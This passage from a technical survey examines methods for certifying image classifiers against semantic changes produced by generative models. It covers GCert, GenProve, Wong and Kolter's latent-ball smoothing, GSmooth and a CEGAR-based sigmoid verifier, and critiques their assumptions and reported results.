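Yuan and colleagues argue that orthogonal directions keep mutations apart, because a code that moves along one of them does not move along the others. That is true of the code, but a certificate concerns the image. Suppose a generator's output has just two features, a smile and a head angle, and

smile = 2z₁, angle = z₂ + z₁²

At z = (0, 0), the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Its singular vectors are the two axes, so the first axis appears to control only the smile. A step of 0.1 along it changes the smile by 0.2 and the angle by only 0.01. But a step of 1 changes the smile by 2 and the angle by 1, because the features are independent only at the starting point, even though the directions are orthogonal throughout.

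The problem comes from using derivatives at a single code to describe a whole segment. Choi and colleagues note that the Jacobian is only a first-order approximation, so they test their estimate by moving codes a fixed distance along each direction and searching for the nearest code that the network could produce. They also review methods that seek one direction to use throughout a GAN's latent space. Those methods worked only in a limited area, and from some starting codes they mixed features or sharply degraded the image. GCert avoids part of this difficulty by computing directions at each photograph's code, but it still assumes that each direction keeps its meaning as far as δmax.

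Even at the starting point, a singular vector need not match a feature that people would name. The decomposition ranks directions by how much they change the pixels. Features that often occur together in the training photographs, such as moustaches and beards, may share one direction. If two directions change the image by the same amount, any pair of orthogonal mixtures of them is an equally valid answer, so the calculation may return a direction that mixes smiling with turning the head. One use that Yuan and colleagues suggest is proving that a feature such as gender does not affect a prediction. If the gender direction also lengthens the hair, the proof may fail because hair length affects the prediction, even if gender does not.

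Image-editing research has since applied similar calculations to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) also computes separate Jacobians inside and outside a chosen region and projects an editing direction to avoid changing the outside. The method explicitly assumes local linearity, meaning that the network's prediction of the clean image is close to a linear function near the current point. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) keeps the edit local by splitting each region's Jacobian into a part shared with other regions and a part specific to that region. An approximate direction is good enough for an editing tool, since the user can see the result and undo it, but a complete verifier checks every image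 on the segment, including those in which something else has changed.

### The continuity penalty

Yuan and colleagues define continuity by two conditions. The distance between two generated images must be at most a constant C times the distance between their codes, which rules out sudden jumps, and different codes must produce different images.

Every ReLU generator meets the upper limit for some C, because it consists of finitely many affine pieces and the steepest piece sets the constant. The limit is therefore informative only when C is small. The lower limit is hard to reconcile with GCert's search for directions, which relies on a low-rank Jacobian and so on many latent directions barely changing the image. *Global versus Localized Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes this as a local collapse. A generator with such directions can't also give clearly different images for all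 different codes. The lower limit might still hold along the segment that GCert verifies, which is enough for a certificate.

To make changes gradual, Yuan and colleagues try to shorten the path that the images follow through pixel space. They adapt an objective from Ramasinghe, Farazi and colleagues, in *Rethinking conditional GAN training*. At each training step, the program draws two random codes z₀ and z₁ and a random number λ between 0 and 1. It takes the intermediate code z = z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀) and adds this penalty to the generator's usual training loss:

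‖λG(z₁) − G(z) − (1 − λ)G(z₀)‖

That is the formula as published, apart from the names of the codes, and one of its signs appears to be wrong. At λ = 0, z is the same as z₀, and the penalty becomes ‖−2G(z₀)‖. This is zero only if every pixel value of G(z₀) is zero. But Yuan and colleagues explain that the penalty should keep the intermediate image close to G(z₀) when z is close to z₀. Changing the last minus to a plus produces the behaviour they describe:

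‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z)‖

For a pixel with value 0.2 in G(z₀) and 0.8 in G(z₁), the corrected penalty pulls the halfway image towards 0.5. The printed penalty pulls it towards 0.3, and near z₀ it pulls towards −0.2, which is outside the valid brightness range of 0 to 1.

The minus sign appears in the equation, in the paper's algorithm and in the example code in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, so it isn't a single misprint. If the experiments used the same line of code, the penalty worked against its purpose, and the usual training loss had to compensate. But the example code may differ from the code that produced the published results, and the sign alone doesn't show that the trained generators were faulty.

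The corrected formula still has a problem, because it pulls the images between two codes towards λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀), a cross-fade of the two end images. In the earlier two-pixel GenProve example, the path went from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The penalty would pull the middle image from (1, 0) towards (0.5, 0.5), the same double exposure that made convex methods fail. If the penalty reached zero for every pair of codes, G would be an affine function, and every latent segment would generate a cross-fade.

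The original training loss discourages cross-fading, since in a GAN the discriminator can learn to reject double exposures as unrealistic. The paper's sample images show digits turning and eyes opening, so the results are evidently far from pure cross-fading. The balance between the two depends on the penalty's weight. Verification may even take less computation as the images get worse, because a straighter path has fewer bends for ExactLine to find.

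The penalty doesn't enforce the lower limit, because a generator that returns the same image for every code has a corrected penalty of zero. Only the original loss keeps the images varied, and it doesn't do so reliably in GANs. Ramasinghe and colleagues name a lack of diversity as one of the main faults of basic conditional GANs.

### Soundness for generated images and for real ones

According to Yuan and colleagues, the whole procedure is sound only if the verifier is sound and the segment includes every mutated image. For the procedure to be complete, the verifier must be complete and the segment must include nothing but mutated images.

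The segment meets both conditions by definition if a mutated image is one that G makes from the segment. But Yuan and colleagues also present certified networks as robust to unseen real inputs, and neither of their proofs holds if a mutated image is a photograph of the same object after a real rotation.

The soundness argument for GCert is that a missing mutated image would require two different codes with the same image, which continuity forbids. But a photograph of a rotated object can be missing because no code produces it or because its code lies off the segment. Neither case requires two codes to share an image, so continuity doesn't rule either out.

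The upper limit isn't enough to ensure completeness. Yuan and colleagues argue that an unwanted image on the segment would require an abrupt change, which would break the limit, but unwanted changes can also be gradual. A face can slowly grow older as it turns without ever changing faster than the limit allows. Their paper also appeals to independence, but the smile-and-angle example shows that orthogonal directions don't guarantee independence along the whole segment.

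### How closely the generator imitates rotation

Since there is no ground truth for "the same face with a different nose", Yuan and colleagues measured correctness on geometric changes to digits. They drew the smallest rectangle that encloses the digit and measured its position, size and angle. To test independence, they applied one kind of change and checked whether the other measurements stayed the same. The other measurements stayed the same in every combination that could be tested with the rectangle. Shearing alters the rectangle's size and angle, so they did not test it against scaling or rotation.

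To test continuity, they took pairs of images that differed by a known amount, such as 30° of rotation, and sampled codes from the segment between the images' codes. A generated image passed if it differed from the two end images no more than they differed from each other. All 10,000 checks passed, across rotations of up to 10° and 30°, shifts and shears of up to 4 and 10, and scalings of up to 20% and 50%.

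This is good evidence that the generator does not overshoot, but little evidence that the change is gradual. A generator that showed the upright digit on the first half of the segment and jumped to the 30° version on the second half would also pass. A cross-fade from a small digit to a larger one can pass too. The rectangle fits one digit or the other, depending on how faint a pixel has to be before the program ignores it, and both sizes are within the permitted range. A stricter test would measure the angle at evenly spaced codes and compare each measurement with the expected angle.

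Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG, a verifier that works from the formula for a rotation or shift. DeepG calculates lower and upper limits on each pixel's value that hold for every angle in a given range. Yuan and colleagues ran both verifiers on 100 MNIST images and recorded the distance between the two limits for each pixel.

| | Rotation up to ±30° | Time | Shift up to ±4 pixels | Time |
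|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, average width | 0.120 | 2.12 s | 0.144 | 2.57 s |
| GCert, average width | 0.075 | 0.16 s | 0.087 | 0.21 s |

GCert's intervals are about 40% narrower than DeepG's. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as around 60%, which matches the same numbers if it means how much wider DeepG's intervals are. The running times are not directly comparable, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because DeepG ran on CPUs and GCert on a GPU. GCert also needs about 150 seconds of training beforehand.

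The widths can't show that GCert describes rotation more precisely, because the two programs enclose different sets. DeepG's intervals have to contain every image the rotation formula produces, while GCert's have to contain only the images its generator produces. If the generator turned the digit by 20° instead of the requested 30°, GCert's intervals would probably shrink and its score would improve. A generator that produced the same image for every input would give a width of zero. One could make the comparison meaningful by rotating the 100 digits with the formula and counting how many of the resulting pixel values fall inside GCert's intervals.

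The comparison with DeepG is unfair to GCert in one respect. It uses intervals, which discard the connections between pixels and which GCert computed only for this comparison. In normal use, GCert passes the exact chain of line segments to the classifier, so a complete verifier analyzes the generator's output without any loss of precision.

That exactness requires a piecewise linear generator. Most image generators end with a sigmoid or similar curve that keeps pixel values within the permitted range. Yuan and colleagues replace it with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) in their MNIST and CelebA generators. This function falls linearly from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is constant elsewhere.

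### Certificates for digits, faces and driving

Yuan and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers on 100 images each, using ExactLine as the verifier. For each image, they found the largest change up to which the classifier kept its prediction, then averaged these tolerances.

| Classifier | Time per image | Rotation | Shift (pixels) | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 0.98 s | 41.1° | 6.5 | 32% |
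| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 1.76 s | 52.9° | 7.6 | 39% |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 3.86 s | 72.3° | 9.1 | 44% |
| Same design, trained on altered digits | 3.85 s | 90.0° | 9.3 | 51% |

They conclude that convolutional layers, greater depth and training on altered digits each make a classifier more robust. The ordering is the same in all three columns and matches what researchers already expected. But each row describes a single trained network, and certified robustness can vary widely between training runs of the same design, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* shows for pixel balls. The fourth classifier's average of exactly 90.0° also looks like the largest angle tested, so its real tolerance could be higher.

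The degrees in the table describe generated digits, and they depend on which rotations the generator was trained on. The example code in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* has one setting that rotates digits by up to 30° and another that rotates them by up to 180°. A generator trained only on rotations up to 30° would have to extrapolate a long way to draw a digit at 72°, and the certificate would not measure how well it did so.

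For faces, Yuan and colleagues used GenProve to verify a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They chose 100 pairs of 64 × 64 photographs from CelebA and altered one photograph in each pair. GenProve then bounded the fraction of the segment on which the decision stayed the same.

- Turning the face: 97.6% to 100%
- Changing the hair colour: 95.0% to 98.1%
- Changing the size of the nose: 90.3% to 95.2%
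- Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses: 60.3% to 69.7%

The eyes clearly stand out, even when their upper bound is compared with the lower bounds for everything else. Yuan and colleagues explain that face recognition networks depend on key features such as the eyes, so closing or covering them removes information the network needs. As in GenProve's moustache test, the generator could also be responsible. If moving along the eye direction also gradually changed the person's identity, the network would be right to change its answer.

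The percentages also depend on where each segment ends. If all the failures occur in the last third of a segment, ending the segment before that third raises the result to 100%. A fair ranking of mutations therefore needs a common scale. In a further experiment on a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, Yuan and colleagues measured the size of a mutation by the average change in the pixels it altered. On this scale, painting styles, weather and local changes such as closed eyes affected the predictions most, while rotations and other geometric changes rarely altered them. But the scale does not account for how many pixels change, so a new painting style that alters all 4,096 pixels of a small photograph can have the same score as an eye movement that alters a hundred.

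The driving experiment used a network that predicts a steering angle from a dashboard camera. Yuan and colleagues selected 500 images of 256 × 128 pixels and added rain or fog at three maximum strengths. They did not rotate the scenes or change their contents, because the correct steering angle would then change too. ExactLine and GenProve would have struggled with networks and images of this size, so they used AI², an incomplete verifier that scales better. It proved that the prediction stayed the same in the following shares of cases:

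| | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

(Four of these six figures cannot be shares of exactly 500 images, which would be multiples of 0.2%. They may be averages over several runs.)

Yuan and colleagues point out that a failed proof here can mean either that the steering really changes or that AI²'s over-approximation was too loose. So the 61.7% for heavy fog is a lower limit on the share of scenes in which the network is robust. Because the strength of the fog is a single number, running the network at a thousand strengths for each failed scene would quickly reveal many of the real changes and show how much of the drop from 96.2% to 61.7% is due to the verifier.

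Yuan and colleagues describe training on photographs from sunny and rainy days, but the released code uses imgaug, a software library, to add simulated rain and fog to ordinary images. A generator trained on these images learns to imitate the simulation. Real rain also wets the road, produces reflections and leaves drops on the lens, and a proof about simulated rain does not cover these effects.

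Other researchers can inspect the code and repeat parts of the work. *USENIX’23 Artifact Appendix* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) describes one basic test, which starts training a generator with the continuity penalty. The appendix does not list expected values for the certification experiments, but the repository includes evaluation scripts.

### Changes outside the segment

Yuan and colleagues treat changes absent from the training data as out of scope. They see a benefit in this restriction, since a generator trained on real faces won't turn an eye into a nose. They also report that retraining with a few dozen images was enough to add a new change. So few images may well be enough for a direction to appear in the latent space, but they are less likely to cover the full range of the change.

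Complete verification is feasible because GCert moves the code along one direction at a time, and ExactLine's polynomial limit on the number of pieces holds only for segments. Yuan and colleagues credit this restriction for the times of under four seconds per digit. GenProve's segments between two photographs benefit just as much. However, the portraits on which GCert found around 35 directions were too large for the verifiers of 2023, and the face certificates are for much smaller images.

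GCert chooses its directions using only the generator, and the directions that change an image most are not necessarily the ones most likely to cause a classifier to make mistakes. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, instead rank StyleGAN2's coordinates by how strongly each one lowers the score of the correct class. They then move along the highest-ranked ones until the classifier's confidence falls to 50%. On digits with added noise and blur, moving along these coordinates introduced more noise, deformed the strokes or hid part of the digit. The method is a form of testing, so it proves nothing about the codes it doesn't visit, but it could help a user of GCert choose which directions to verify first.

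Verifying each direction separately does not cover combinations of directions. Suppose a classifier keeps its label as long as a + b is below 1.5, where a is how far the eyes close and b is how much the nose grows, each between 0 and 1. When only one of them changes, the other stays at 0, so the sum never exceeds 1 and both proofs succeed. But when both are 0.8, the sum is 1.6 and the label changes. A 35-dimensional box has about 34 billion corners, and segments from its centre along the 35 directions reach none of them. Yuan and colleagues include attackers among the threats that certification should cover, and attackers have no reason to alter only the eyes or only the nose if they can alter both.

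## Balls in the latent space of a conditional autoencoder

A ball of latent codes covers combinations of changes that separate segments miss. In 2020, Wong and Kolter proposed learning such a ball from examples, and they presented the work at ICLR in 2021. Their generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE trained on pairs of images, each with an original x and an altered version x̃.

### A ball scaled and shifted for each image

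Training uses two networks besides the decoder G. The encoder takes both images and returns a mean μ(x, x̃) and spread σ(x, x̃) for the code. The prior network takes only the original and returns a mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). Training rewards accurate reproduction of x̃ and penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's.

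Once training is over, the prior network and the decoder define the perturbation set:

S(x) = {G(z, x) : z = μ(x) + u·σ(x), ‖u‖ ≤ ε}

The multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. The vector u ranges over the same ball for every image, while z ranges over an ellipsoid whose centre and widths depend on x.

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter take pairs held out from training and measure how far the encoder's mean code lies from the centre of the ball, in units of u. The largest distance becomes the radius:

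ε = max ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖

They would rather make the ball too large than too small, because a small one would leave out changes an attacker could make. In their experiment on image corruptions, the rule gave ε = 28, and no mean code in the test set lay farther out than 26.6. The drawback of using a maximum is that one odd pair can set the radius for every image.

### Two properties and two theorems

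Wong and Kolter want a learned set to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property limits the approximation error, which is the distance from a real x̃ to the nearest image in S(x). The "sufficient likelihood" property requires the model to give x̃ at least a stated average probability density over random codes from the ball, drawn from a normal distribution truncated at radius ε. Verification depends on the first property, while the second is a reason to use random samples from the set as extra training images.

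The first theorem derives closeness from the training objective. Take one pair, and let e be an upper bound on the decoder's expected squared error when the codes come from the encoder. Let Kᵢ/2 be an upper bound on the KL divergence in latent coordinate i. Choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then some code satisfies both

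‖u‖ ≤ Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

‖G(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ e / (1 − α)

where B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach 0.

The proof first shows that at least one code within r of the encoder's mean gives a squared error of at most e/(1 − α), because otherwise the codes in that region alone would push the average above e. The KL bounds then limit how far this code can be from the centre of the prior network's ball.

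Under the same assumptions, the second theorem bounds the average squared error over random codes from the ball by He/(1 − α). The factor H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ, so this bound is much looser. Wong and Kolter consider some looseness desirable, because a set that contains both fog and blur can't have all of its images close to one foggy picture.

### What the theorems leave open

Wu and colleagues, who verify sets of the same kind deterministically, summarise the first theorem more strongly than the original states it. They say that a small loss over the whole population ensures, "with high probability over the latent space", that any real pair has a code nearby. The original theorem covers a pair only if the bounds e and Kᵢ hold for that pair. Training lowers the average error, but one pair in a hundred can still have nearly a hundred times that average. The probability is also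 over randomly drawn codes, so it isn't the chance that the set contains the next photograph a camera takes.

The ball used in the experiments is also somewhat too small for the theorem to apply. The corruption model has about 500 latent coordinates and an average KL divergence of 69. With α = ½, r is about 22 and the square root is about 12, which gives a radius of at least 34, more than the 28 that Wong and Kolter used. Their evidence that the smaller ball contains good approximations is therefore the error they measured on test pairs.

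Neither property limits what else the ball contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error falls towards zero while the maximum rises without limit. So a well-trained decoder may produce a few very bad images, and a verifier that covers every code in the ball has to cover those too.

### Randomized smoothing

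To certify a classifier over the ball, Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier out of the old one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the version they adapted, which works on pixels. It starts from any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier F adds random noise η to the image, with standard deviation s at every pixel value, and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

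F(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Suppose f gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. If x moves a short distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so A can't lose its majority at once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible f has a flat boundary between the labels, perpendicular to the move. Even then, A keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

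d < R = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius follows from p alone.

A program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates it by sampling. In the experiments, it used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it reports a label and a radius, certifying that the label holds for every input within that radius. Because p is estimated by sampling, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is false.

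Because the theorem holds for any f, the method works on networks far too large for other verifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5. The guarantee applies only to F, so f may still misclassify an image inside the radius. Anyone who deploys F also has to estimate its output by sampling, and an attacker may be able to make that procedure abstain.

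### Smoothing over latent codes

Wong and Kolter keep the original image x fixed and add the noise to the code. With G(u, x) now standing for the image decoded from the scaled code u, the smoothed classifier is

F(u; x) = the label f is most likely to give to G(u + η, x)

If f gives label A to a share p of the images generated around u = 0, then F(u; x) is A for every u with ‖u‖ < s·Φ⁻¹(p). This holds for a decoder of any size and with any activation functions, because the decoder counts as part of the base classifier.

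The certificate establishes that for every code within the radius, more than half of the codes drawn randomly around it produce images that f labels A. It doesn't establish that f gives that label to G(u, x) itself, so it differs from the property f(G(z)) = y that ExactLine proves along a segment.

With latent noise, F is also difficult to use on real images, because computing F(u; x) requires the original x and a camera supplies only the altered image x̃. Pixel noise avoids this problem. Adding η to an altered image x + d is the same as adding d + η to the original, so the certificate directly covers what F does when it receives the altered image. Running the same procedure with latent noise on x̃ generates alterations of an already altered image, and the certificate covers this only if altering an image by u and then by η gives the same result as altering it once by u + η. Adding brightness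 meets this condition until pixels reach white, but pixelation doesn't, because pixelating an image again with a different block size can produce an image that no single pixelation of the original would give.

The noise also reaches far beyond the certified region. In k dimensions, its typical length is s√k. With the 10,000 samples that Wong and Kolter used for each corrupted photograph, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.2s, and only if all 10,000 generated images receive the same label. With 500 coordinates, a typical noisy code is about seven times that far from the centre. Certifying the whole ball of radius 28 would therefore mean sampling codes almost 200 from the centre, where nothing in the training makes the decoder produce realistic images. The certificate would still be valid, but obtaining it would require f to label those images consistently.

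### Corruptions of small photographs

The first main experiment applied 12 corruptions, including blurs, fog, frost, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression, to CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest severity. This produced 600,000 corrupted images for training and 120,000 for testing. To measure the first property, Wong and Kolter searched the ball for the code whose image was closest to each real corrupted photograph. These closest images had a mean squared error of 0.005 per pixel value, compared with 0.029 for random images from the set.

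If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values in a photograph is a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of ImageNet test images at a distance of 3, and those images have many more pixels. A pixel-space certificate is therefore unlikely to extend from the generated image to the real one.

The corruptions lie at different distances from the centre of the ball. A ball of radius 5 contains all of the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but excludes fog, frost, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. Wong and Kolter report accuracy at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes. A result at 3.9 therefore covers a few kinds of corruption fairly completely but provides little information about fog, frost or snow.

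They trained classifiers in several ways and then searched the latent ball for codes that made each one fail. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | Attacked, 2.7 | Attacked, 3.9 | Attacked, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted photographs | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
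| On random images from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on the learned set beat training on the corrupted photographs in every column, including those for real corruptions of kinds that neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on. The paper's text overstates one gain by comparing 66% at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on corrupted photographs. The 17.8% is the result at radius 10.2, and the result at 3.9 is 37.2%. All the accuracies under attack are upper bounds, because a stronger search might find more failures.

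For the smoothed classifiers, Wong and Kolter chose three noise levels so that the largest certifiable radius would be 2.7, 3.9 or 10.2:

| Noise s | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | Certified, 2.7 | Certified, 3.9 | Certified, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

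The zeros in the first two rows follow from the choice of noise. The zero in the last row is a real failure, because the method certified nothing at a radius large enough to include most of the weather corruptions. Wong and Kolter suggest that the random codes were too far out, at a length of about 23. But that is the typical length for s = 1. At s = 3.19 the typical length would be about 71, well outside the ball of radius 28, which makes their explanation more plausible.

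The 86.7% certified at radius 2.7 is doubtful because it equals the clean accuracy. At this noise level, a radius of 2.7 requires f to label 80% of the noisy copies correctly, and a radius of 3.9 requires 89%. For the reported figures to be right, every correctly classified photograph would have to reach 80%, but more than half of them would have to stay below 89%. A copying error seems more likely.

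### Changes of lighting

The second experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. None of these conditions is the original, so Wong and Kolter trained the autoencoder on random pairs from the same scene. The ball had a radius of 17, and the closest images in it had a mean squared error of 0.006 on scenes held out from training. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper.

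On real photographs under varied lighting, a network trained on the photographs themselves labelled 45.2% of pixels correctly, while one trained on attacks within the learned set labelled 41.7% correctly. Under attack at the full radius, the first network scored 27.1% and the second 35.4%. Training with the learned set improved accuracy on real corruptions, but for lighting it made the network more resistant to generated attacks and less accurate on real photographs.

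The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, and 12.4% had certificates at radius 7.35, the median distance of the lighting codes. Wong and Kolter describe this as certifying robustness to half of the lighting changes, but the certificates cover only that 12.4% of pixels and apply to votes over generated images. With 256 latent coordinates and s = 6.9, the typical noise vector had a length of about 110, more than six times the radius of the ball.

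### The cost of pairs and ways around it

Pairs are easy to make when software produces the alteration, but in that case a program already defines the change. For lighting, someone must photograph each scene repeatedly while nothing in it moves. For snow, one would need photographs of the same street with and without snow, with the same cars in the same places. A test on MNIST suggests that each original needs few altered versions. With a single rotated, scaled and shifted copy of each digit, the closest images were as accurate as with an unlimited supply of copies.

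Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, avoided the need for pairs by using MUNIT, an image translation method that, like CycleGAN, learns from two unmatched collections. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same approach and reports that training with it gave higher measured (not certified) accuracy than both standard training and training on pixel balls under changes in lighting, haze, snow and contrast. Without pairs, there is no real altered version of a given image to compare with the generated set, so nobody can measure the approximation error that Wong and Kolter use to support their sets.

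Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, took on the problem of smoothing an image that is already altered. They train a network to imitate a known alteration, such as zoom blur, with a parameter θ for its strength. The network encodes θ and the image separately and adds the two encodings in a hidden layer. Extra noise in that layer, with standard deviation s₂, compensates for the fact that two blurs in a row need not equal one stronger blur. With noise s₁ on θ, and with p_A and p_B the shares of the two leading labels, the certified radius is

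R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / 2M, where M = max √(1/s₁² + ‖D‖²/s₂²)

The matrix D measures how far successive alterations are from being additive in the hidden layer. If D is zero, the formula reduces to the one for pixel noise. The certificate then applies to the smoothed classifier's prediction on the altered image, which is the guarantee required in deployment.

Hao and colleagues also prove that if the imitation is within a small distance ε′ of the real alteration, the radius for the real alteration is at least R(1 − Aε′), where the constant A doesn't depend on the classifier. After this correction, they certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images against pixelation, 44.6% against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus blur. The correction needs an error bound that holds over the whole certified range, which an average over test images wouldn't provide. Training also needs alterations of known strength,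 so the method suits blur better than real snow. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies changes such as translation and gamma correction without a learned imitation, but only if they are "resolvable", meaning that two changes in a row always amount to a single change of the same kind.

More recent work smooths over generated images for other purposes. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates new views of a radar image and combines the classifier's answers. For the same number of classifier runs, this resisted pixel attacks better than ordinary noise, although generating the views took more computation. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses latent noise to compare an ordinary bird classifier with one that first predicts named features such as wing colour. The ordinary classifier generally had larger certified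 radii. The comparison uses images the generator produced, so it needs no pairs, but none of the certified balls is centred on a real photograph.

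## Verifying classifier and generator together when the generator ends in a sigmoid

Randomized smoothing works with any generator, but its certificates describe majority votes over noisy codes. Wu and colleagues, who presented their work at the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in 2023, wanted a proof about the classifier itself, over the kind of learned set that Wong and Kolter had introduced. The difficulty is the generator's last layer, which usually keeps pixel values in range with a sigmoid,

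ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, or with tanh, a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. Because these functions bend everywhere, the composed network isn't piecewise linear. ExactLine has no straight pieces to find, and a complete verifier for ReLU networks has no finite list of cases to check. GCert avoids the problem by replacing the curve with ReLUs. Wu and colleagues keep the sigmoid and approximate it, adding precision only where a proof needs it.

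### The refinement loop

Several verifiers could already handle sigmoids in 2022. They enclosed each curve between straight lines and checked the property on the enclosure. If the check failed, they had no way to improve the enclosure and try again. Wu and colleagues add a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, an established technique in software and hardware verification:

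1. **Enclose.** A fast method called DeepPoly calculates the range of inputs that can reach each sigmoid, then draws one line above the curve and one below it over that range. The ReLUs stay exact.
2. **Try to prove.** Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise linear networks, searches the enclosed network for a violation. If there is none, the property also holds for the real network.
3. **Inspect.** If Marabou finds a violation, it returns a value for every neuron. The program compares each sigmoid's assigned output with the correct one. If they all agree, the counterexample is real and the program reports it.
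4. **Refine.** If some outputs disagree, the counterexample is spurious. The program tightens the enclosure of those sigmoids and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the spurious counterexample gives a sigmoid the input p and a wrong output. The program adds a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at p:

h(x) = ρ(p) + β(x − p) for x ≤ p

h(x) = ρ(p) + γ(x − p) for x > p

If the wrong output was too low, the sigmoid's output must now be at least h(x), and if it was too high, at most h(x).

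The slopes β and γ must keep h on the correct side of the curve over the whole range. For a lower bound on the left half of the sigmoid, a single straight line is enough, because the curve bends upwards and stays above its tangent at p. On the right half the curve bends downwards, so the program uses two chords, which join p to the ends of the range. If the range includes the midpoint, the program combines these rules. Some of the resulting slopes are valid but not the best possible, which Wu and colleagues accept to avoid a search.

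Each bend gives Marabou another pair of cases to check, so the program adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. An MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids, one for each pixel, but correcting a single one is enough to rule out a particular counterexample.

### One refinement on a single sigmoid

Let the latent code be one number x between 0 and 4, and let one pixel have brightness ρ(x). Suppose the classifier gives label A when this pixel is brighter than a threshold that depends on the rest of the image. To keep the example to one sigmoid, let that threshold be piecewise linear in the code:

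t(x) = 0.4 + 0.2 · min(x, 2)

The best straight lower bound on this range is the chord from (0, 0.5) to (4, 0.982).

| x | True brightness | First lower bound | Refined lower bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.8 |

At x = 2, the first bound allows a brightness of 0.741, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so Marabou could return this as a counterexample. The true brightness is 0.881, so the counterexample is spurious, and the program adds a bound that bends at p = 2. The sigmoid is concave here, so the pieces of the new bound are chords, with slopes β = 0.190 and γ = 0.051.

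The new bound and the threshold are both linear between neighbouring rows, so checking the rows is enough. The bound is above the threshold in every row, by at least 0.081 (at x = 2), so the proof succeeds. The new bound is still loose elsewhere. At x = 1 it is 0.690 and the true value is 0.731, but a tighter bound is unnecessary because the threshold there is only 0.6.

### Progress without guaranteed termination

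Wu and colleagues prove that the loop is sound and that each refinement excludes the counterexample that prompted it, but they don't prove that the loop ends. Each refinement makes the enclosure exact at one input of one sigmoid, and there are infinitely many inputs, so Marabou may keep returning new spurious counterexamples. The loop may also fail to disprove a false property, because it accepts a counterexample only when every sigmoid has its correct value. An implementation needs some numerical tolerance for that comparison.

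A complete method is possible in principle, because verification is decidable for networks with a single layer of sigmoids, which is the arrangement here. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing this, but they describe the procedure as computationally prohibitive. In their experiments, they stop each attempt after 20 minutes.

### Small networks and small latent regions

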